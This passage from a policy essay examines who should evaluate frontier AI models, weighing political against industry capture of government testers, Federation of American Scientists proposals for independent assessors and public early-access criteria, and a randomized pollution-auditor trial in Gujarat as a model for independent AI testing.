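Political control can be a danger even without industry control. Officials, not companies, removed CAISI's director in April and halted its reports in June. An agency can also hide bad news to protect its own plans, as the Atomic Energy Commission did. But the two kinds of control can overlap. Transformer lists several business leaders among the people competing to influence the president over the Anthropic export controls, and a White House economic official pushed for terms friendlier to industry. Moving testers away from companies and closer to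 the president might therefore leave the same firms with influence through fewer people.

### Who should check the measures?

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes an outside check on the classified system created after Mythos. It objects that the NSA's director can both set the standard for a "covered" model and decide whether a model meets it. Under the proposal, the Defense Department would choose federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as independent assessors. Federal agencies would still make the final decisions.

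These centers have secure facilities, technical staff and existing government contracts. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't rely on developers for money. The plan therefore deals well with the conflict of interest in the PIP case. It takes some extra time and money, which the Federation considers manageable.

The plan does less to prevent political control. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so the department would choose the assessors who check one of its own agencies, and many of the assessors depend on its contracts. MITRE, which runs another of the proposed centers, also receives NIST money to promote AI in manufacturing. A rule allowing assessors to report disagreements directly to Congress would help. The plan also covers only the cyber benchmarks, and it would not let assessors see a model whose developer declined to take part.

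The Federation's second proposal is that NIST publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that receive early access to advanced models. Public criteria would make favoritism easier to spot. But early access is commercially valuable, so companies would have a strong reason to lobby NIST over the wording, which would test how well the agency can resist pressure from firms it works with.

Experimental evidence suggests that changing who chooses and pays auditors can make their reports more accurate. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Normally, plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In the treatment group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of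 the measurements. Later they also paid auditors for accuracy. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the plants reduced their pollution.

The changes were made together, so it is hard to say which mattered most. Repeating a pollution reading is also much easier than repeating a large biology trial. But AI testing could copy the basic design. Developers could pay into a common fund, and a public body could assign evaluators and have a second team repeat some of the tests. Anthropic expects to invest $200 million a year, and a tenth of that would be twice CAISI's appropriation.

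Even well-paid, independent evaluators need someone to act on what they find. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions about AI development. A government could reduce that risk by requiring developers to respond publicly to each serious finding within a fixed time. A company could still reject the advice, but it would have to give its reasons, and the evaluators could say whether those reasons matched the evidence they had seen.
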